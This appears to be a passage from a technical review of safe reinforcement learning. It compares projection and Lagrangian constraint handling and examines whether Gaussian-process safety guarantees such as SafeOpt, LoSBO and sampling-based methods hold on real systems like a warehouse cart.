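*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect. Its algorithm, CoMOGA, handles several rewards at once by looking for the smallest step, measured with the Fisher matrix, that improves every reward by a chosen amount and keeps every linearised cost within its limit. If the current policy is already over a limit, the algorithm ignores the rewards and projects the policy back onto the linearised limits.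 In both cases, it scales down any step that would leave the trust region.

The researchers then replaced only the constraint handling with a Lagrangian method and kept the rest of the algorithm. They tested both versions on simulated two-legged and four-legged robots, which had to follow speed commands and save energy under constraints on balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts. The original version satisfied the constraints, but the Lagrangian version was unstable in handling them. This is good evidence for projection on these tasks. However, the Lagrangian version had to adjust three multipliers at once, and the result may not carry over to a single limit or to sparse costs like those in the navigation tasks.

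A decisive experiment would extend this design to a single cost limit. Every learner would use the same reward step, network, batch size and cost estimator. They would differ only in whether they set the weight on cost by full projection, partial projection, a plain multiplier or a PID multiplier. Each would get the same number of tuning runs, because otherwise a badly chosen $\beta$ could decide the result. The tasks would include smooth and sparse costs, and the researchers would record the excess cost from the first episode onwards as well as the final policy's return and cost.

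Five runs per method would be too few. If the costs of separate runs have a standard deviation of 20, detecting a true difference of 10 between two methods' mean costs with 80% probability takes about 63 runs per method.

Varying the batch size would also test whether noise explains projection's poor results on navigation. If so, projection should catch up with the multipliers as batches grow. If projection still exceeds the limit in a small problem where the learner can compute the cost and its gradient exactly, the linear approximation must be the cause, and shorter steps should help more than extra data.

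## Whether Gaussian-process guarantees hold on the real system

Projection and penalties correct a policy after its cost appears in the data. Gaussian-process methods are meant to identify danger before the policy runs, and many come with a safety theorem. The usefulness of such a theorem for a particular warehouse cart depends on what the theorem's probability refers to.

SafePen approves a policy if the cart stays short of the walkway in, say, 90% of the futures the model predicts. The policy is then safe according to the model, but the real cart has one fixed set of dynamics, which the model may not describe well. A guarantee on the real system would say that, for any cart satisfying certain assumptions, the learner fails with probability at most $\delta$, where the only randomness is the noise in the data.

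Suppose a factory builds 1,000 carts whose dynamics are random draws from the model's prior, and the model's intervals contain the true dynamics for 950 of them. The intervals are then right for 95% of carts on average. The other 50 carts may have a braking quirk that the intervals miss almost every time, and the 95% average does not protect an engineer who owns one of them.

### The confidence bound

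The standard guarantee on the system is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x) \quad\text{for every input } x \text{ and every number of trials } t.$$

(Sui and colleagues write the multiplier as $\sqrt\beta$.) Srinivas and colleagues proved the first bound of this form in 2010, and Chowdhury and Gopalan tightened it in 2017. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a version that a computer can evaluate directly:

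$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sigma_n}\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_t + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}, \qquad \gamma_t = \tfrac12\ln\det\!\big(I + K/\sigma_n^2\big).$$

The paper's printed formula leaves out the $\tfrac12$, but the derivation below includes it. $R$ limits the size of the noise and equals its standard deviation if the noise is Gaussian. In the model, the assumed noise variance is $\sigma_n^2$.

The information gain $\gamma_t$ measures how much the trials reveal about the function. With $\sigma_f = 1$ and $\sigma_n^2 = 0.01$, one trial gives a gain of 2.3. A second trial at the same input raises the gain only to 2.7, while a second trial far away raises it to 4.6. The 2010 and 2017 bounds use the largest gain that any $t$ trials could give, which is harder to compute and makes the intervals wider.

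$B$ is an upper limit on the norm of $f$ in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that the kernel can build. For a weighted sum of kernel bumps, $f = \sum_i \alpha_i k(\cdot, x_i)$, the norm is given by

$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

A single bump of height 1 has norm 1 when $\sigma_f = 1$. Functions that change sharply over a short distance have much larger norms.

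In the SafeOpt example, the learner needed a lower bound of at least 0.4 at a braking gain of 2.0 to certify the neighbouring gains, and one trial with a score of 0.8 was enough. The table shows what happens with the theoretical $\beta$ at $\delta = 0.05$ if every repeated trial also scores 0.8.

| Assumed norm $B$ | $\beta$ after one trial | Lower bound at 2.0 | Trials needed to certify a neighbour |
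|---|---|---|---|
| none ($\beta$ fixed at 2) | 2.0 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 0.27 | 2 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 8 | 11.3 | −0.33 | 9 |

Doubling the assumed norm $B$ from 2 to 4 widens the interval by 38%, and doubling it again to 8 widens it by another 55%. As $B$ grows larger relative to the noise term, each further doubling of $B$ comes closer to doubling the interval's width.

### When the assumptions are true

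If the kernel and the norm are right, the bound holds and isn't very wide. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, generated 50 random functions and drew 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy points from each. With the squared exponential kernel, cutting the allowed failure probability $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised the average width multiplier $\beta$ from 4.20 to 4.88, so the intervals were only 16% wider. At both settings, they contained the whole function every time.

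The researchers also used the intervals in an existing predictive controller for a mass on a spring with unknown friction. Without data, the controller had to allow for a friction term anywhere between −7 and 7. After 100 measurements, it could use much more of the permitted range of states and was still guaranteed to satisfy the constraints with 99.9% probability. They had generated the friction themselves, so they knew its norm.

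Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, do not need the norm because they assume that the real function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. They bound the error on a finite grid and extend the bound to the points in between with Lipschitz constants estimated from the Gaussian process. This is easier to apply, but the probability that the bound holds is again an average over possible carts.

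The two assumptions are also incompatible. With probability one, a function drawn from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel has an infinite norm under that kernel, which violates the assumption that the norm is finite. An engineer who doubts that one theorem applies therefore can't fall back on the other.

### Nobody knows the norm

Under the kernel in the braking example, a score function that rises from 0.8 at a gain of 2.0 to 1.0 at a gain of 1.8 can have a norm as low as 1.05, while one that falls from 0.8 to −1 over the same distance has a norm of at least 4.6. An engineer who sets the norm bound $B = 2$ therefore assumes that there is no such drop, even though she wanted to use the method to find out whether there is one.

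Fiedler, Menn and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing this norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Several give only lower bounds. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot currently ensure safety in practice as long as their safety depends on such an upper bound.

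Practitioners have mostly replaced $\beta$ with a constant. The quadrotor study used 2, GoSafe used 3, and Sukhija and colleagues used 4. These experiments went well, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

To measure the consequences, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt on 100 random functions whose norm was exactly 10. They did 10,000 runs of 20 trials on each function, and set $\delta = 0.01$ wherever they used the theoretical $\beta$. The last row shows a fix that uses only a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise.

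| Setting | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| Norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| Norm assumed to be 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| Norm assumed to be 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz constant only | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.9% |

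Even with an assumed norm of 2.5, the average violation rate across all functions stayed below the permitted 1%. But the rate on the worst function was 13 times the limit, and the theorem is supposed to hold for every function. Overestimating the norm is safe but often useless, since doubling the correct value left two thirds of the runs stuck at the start.

In a separate test, intervals of two standard deviations missed the true function somewhere in 27% of data sets on average. This rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across runs and functions. The data covered only a quarter of the range checked, so many of these misses were probably extrapolation errors. SafeOpt violates safety less often than this because a miss matters only where it leads SafeOpt to certify an unsafe policy as safe.

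### Kernel settings fitted to the same data

The theorem also assumes the kernel is known, but users normally fit the length-scale to the data. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) explains why this can make a model overconfident. With few observations, short and long length-scales often explain the data about equally well, and the fitting procedure picks the most likely one.

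For example, for the two acceleration trials in the first section, the marginal likelihood is 1.5 times higher with a length-scale of 3 than with 1. This is hardly any evidence for 3, but choosing it makes the error bars beyond the data much narrower.

In the 2021 tests, Fiedler and colleagues gave the model a length-scale of 0.5 when the true one was 0.2. At $\delta = 0.1$ the intervals failed more often than allowed for 2 of the 50 functions, and at $\delta = 0.0001$ for 13 of them. Functions generated by another standard method produced no such failures, so a benchmark can easily miss the problem.

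A length-scale that is too short is much less dangerous. Fiedler and colleagues state that the bound still holds unchanged, and it held in all their tests. Their claim is slightly too strong, because a function has a larger norm under a shorter length-scale. With one input, using 0.2 instead of 0.5 can multiply the norm by up to $\sqrt{0.5/0.2} \approx 1.6$, so $B$ has to rise too.

Capone and colleagues cover a whole range of length-scales at once. They choose a range that contains the true one with high probability, given a prior over the settings, and use the standard deviation from the shortest. With $d$ inputs and length-scales between $\ell'_i$ and $\ell''_i$, the interval's half-width becomes

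$$\sqrt{\prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\ell''_i}{\ell'_i}}\;\left(\beta + \frac{2\|y\|}{\sigma_n}\right)\sigma_{\ell'}(x),$$

where $\beta$ is the largest multiplier needed for any length-scale in the range. For the two trials above and a range from 1 to 3, a multiplier of 2 turns into 53. Most of the increase comes from the term with $\|y\|$, a worst-case allowance for the different means that different length-scales predict. Capone and colleagues suggest replacing it with a smaller value if the means turn out to be close, which would bring the multiplier down to about 5 here.

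Fiedler and colleagues also derived a bound that tolerates a wrong kernel. It contained every function in the test that had caused failures, but its intervals were about 95 wide on average. The functions had a norm of 2, which already confined them to values between −2 and 2, so intervals this wide are useless to a controller.

### Guarantees that don't need the norm

The Lipschitz-only method in the table, LoSBO, keeps the Gaussian process but doesn't let it decide what is safe. After a trial at $\theta$ with score $y$, the learner certifies $\theta'$ if

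$$y - E - L\|\theta-\theta'\| \ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible noise. With a score of 0.8, $L = 4$ and $E = 0.2$, the cart's learner can move up to 0.15 in either direction. The multiplier $\beta$ now affects only which certified policy the learner tries next, so the engineer can tune it freely. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, no trial is ever unsafe.

This is an improvement because it makes the guarantee depend on two numbers that an engineer is more likely to know. The experiment didn't test how accurately she would have to know them. Fiedler and colleagues computed $L$ from the true function and added 10%, so the absence of violations follows from the theorem. The proof also doesn't apply exactly to Gaussian noise, which is unbounded.

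Another option is to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this separately for different regions, so that the learner can explore faster where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* proves safety for the complete algorithm, whereas earlier work had only shown that the estimate is probably high enough. But the learner collects its scores from policies that looked safe, and those scores may not reveal a sharp drop further away. Any such theorem must therefore assume that the untested policies resemble the tested ones in some way.

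*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) instead guarantees that the share of unsafe trials stays below a target. Its learner does this by adjusting the intervals as it observes violations. In one experiment the target was 30%, which could be acceptable if a failed trial only wastes time, but not for a cart next to a walkway.

### How errors grow over an episode

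A method that forecasts whole trips has a further problem, because an error at one step changes the input to the next. Suppose each prediction can be wrong by $w$, and the controlled cart multiplies the difference between two states by at most $L_f$ per step. The error then satisfies

$$e_{t+1} \le L_f\,e_t + w.$$

With $w = 0.02$ metres, the error after 25 steps can reach 0.19 metres if $L_f = 0.9$, 0.5 metres if $L_f = 1$, and almost 2 metres if $L_f = 1.1$. The walkway begins half a metre beyond the mark, so the forecast is useful only if the controller pulls nearby trajectories together.

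In his thesis, Polymenakos derives a bound for such chains of predictions. He draws a box around the predicted state and bounds how far the Gaussian process could move any state in the box. He then makes the next box just large enough to keep the total chance that the state leaves a box, at this step or any earlier one, below $\epsilon$. Unlike moment matching, the bound doesn't require the forecast to be Gaussian.

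In a test on a simulated mountain car with five control actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, 91.6% of 1,000 simulator trajectories stayed within the boxes. However, the velocity bound grew from 0.02 to about 0.6, more than the highest speed in the forecast. On five small linear and quadratic systems, between 3.5% and 9.6% of sampled transitions fell outside the boxes.

These results support the way the method propagates uncertainty. However, the proof assumes that the real dynamics are a draw from the fitted Gaussian process, so it doesn't cover modelling error. In the worst case, computation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which could make the method too slow to use during policy search.

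Koller and colleagues (2018) combine a reachable set with the confidence bound, which covers modelling error if its assumptions hold. They start with an ellipsoid that contains the current state. At each step they approximate the mean dynamics by a linear function around the centre, add the largest error this could cause and the largest error the confidence interval allows, and enclose the result in a new ellipsoid. The learner accepts a plan only if all the ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and the last one lies in a region where a known controller is safe.

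The confidence bound holds for all inputs at once, so the failure probability $\delta$ applies once to the whole chain, rather than adding up over steps as it does in the shield of Goodall and Belardinelli. The method also handles a floor that is more slippery than predicted for the whole trip, because it assumes the worst error at every step.

This makes the method cautious. In the earlier example with 25 steps and a standard deviation of 0.02 metres per second at each, the reachable set with intervals of two standard deviations allows for an error of 1 metre per second in the final speed, which is five times too wide if the errors are independent. With a multiplier of 5.3, the allowance grows to 2.65 metres per second, and the learner would reject most plans that bring the cart near the mark.

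Polymenakos also considers the constants in Koller and colleagues' bound very difficult to compute in practice. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe list the Koller paper among those that chose a constant $\beta$ ad hoc, so the full guarantee doesn't cover its experiments either.

### What happens with more data

More data narrows the intervals, but exact Gaussian-process inference solves a linear system with one row per data point, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of points. A cart with ten control steps per second collects 36,000 transitions in an hour, which produces a kernel matrix with 1.3 billion entries that takes up about 10 gigabytes. Ten hours of driving would require a thousand times as much computing time as one hour.

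The simplest remedy is to keep only some of the data. Fiedler and colleagues point out that this leaves the bound valid as long as the learner doesn't refit the kernel settings. For example, the learner can keep the points where the model is most uncertain. But the choice must not depend on the measured outcomes. Deleting trips with unusually hard braking, for instance, would bias the model in a way the theorem doesn't account for.

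Sparse approximations summarise all the data with a smaller model. They keep the guarantee only if the errors in the mean and standard deviation have known numerical bounds and the engineer widens the interval to account for them. Without these bounds, an approximation can look accurate and still make the intervals too narrow.

### Replacing the worst case with samples

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) uses sampled dynamics functions instead of ellipsoids or moment matching. The learner draws $M$ complete functions from the Gaussian process and clips each one to the confidence intervals. It then looks for the policy with the highest predicted return, subject to the expected cost staying at least a margin below the limit on every sampled function. A further constraint makes the learner visit uncertain states if it would not learn enough from the highest-return policy.

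The safety theorem needs three assumptions:

- The noise in the dynamics is Gaussian.
- The engineer has an initial model, and the norm of its error is at most a known $B$ for each state variable.
- At least one policy stays below the cost limit by a margin $\Delta$ on every function that the initial model allows.

The second assumption brings back the unknown norm. The proof then shows that, with enough samples, at least one of them probably lies within a small distance $\zeta$ of the real dynamics everywhere. A policy that is safe on all the samples is also safe on that one, and the margin covers the remaining difference. For $d$ state variables, the required number of samples is

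$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-d\,(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))}\big)},$$

where $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function from a zero-mean Gaussian process stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere.

The paper calls this number potentially large but doesn't work out an example. For the cart, take two state variables, $B = 2$, a prior standard deviation of 1 and noise of 0.1. Let a trip last 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, and let the starting policy be 10 below the limit. The theorem then requires

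$$\zeta < \frac{0.1 \times 10}{\sqrt2 \times 100^2} \approx 0.00007.$$

Even at a single input, only about one random function in 18,000 comes that close to zero. At $\delta = 0.05$, $M$ must therefore exceed 50 billion, and the true requirement is higher because the function has to be that close at every input. Doubling $B$ would multiply the number by about 160,000.

The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 samples. With the numbers above, the formula's guaranteed probability that at least one of them is close enough is at most two in a billion.

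A different argument better explains why 30 samples might be enough. If the real cart's dynamics were another draw from the same distribution, a policy chosen in advance would have a higher cost on the real cart than on all 30 samples with probability 1/31, or about 3%. The actual risk would be somewhat higher because the learner chooses its policy to satisfy these same samples. This argument also supports safety only according to the model, since it treats the real cart as a random draw from it.

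On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the method kept the cost within the limit in every episode of five training runs. A version that checked only the model's mean prediction exceeded the limit on both tasks. The theorem doesn't cover these tests, because they drew a new random error at every step instead of following one function through the episode. In a smaller comparison, the theorem's sampling scheme also produced no violations, but drawing new functions after each episode led to slight violations on the pole task.

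The researchers replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks for a real remote-controlled race car. The car's state and action, including recent history, had 45 dimensions, and an exact Gaussian process would have needed too much computation, which grows with the cube of the number of data points. Training started from 25,000 transitions recorded with a safe policy. The cost measured the energy lost in collisions, and its limit allowed light contact with the tyres that served as obstacles. In three training runs of 75 episodes, the car's return improved and its cost stayed within the limit. A version that used the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs.
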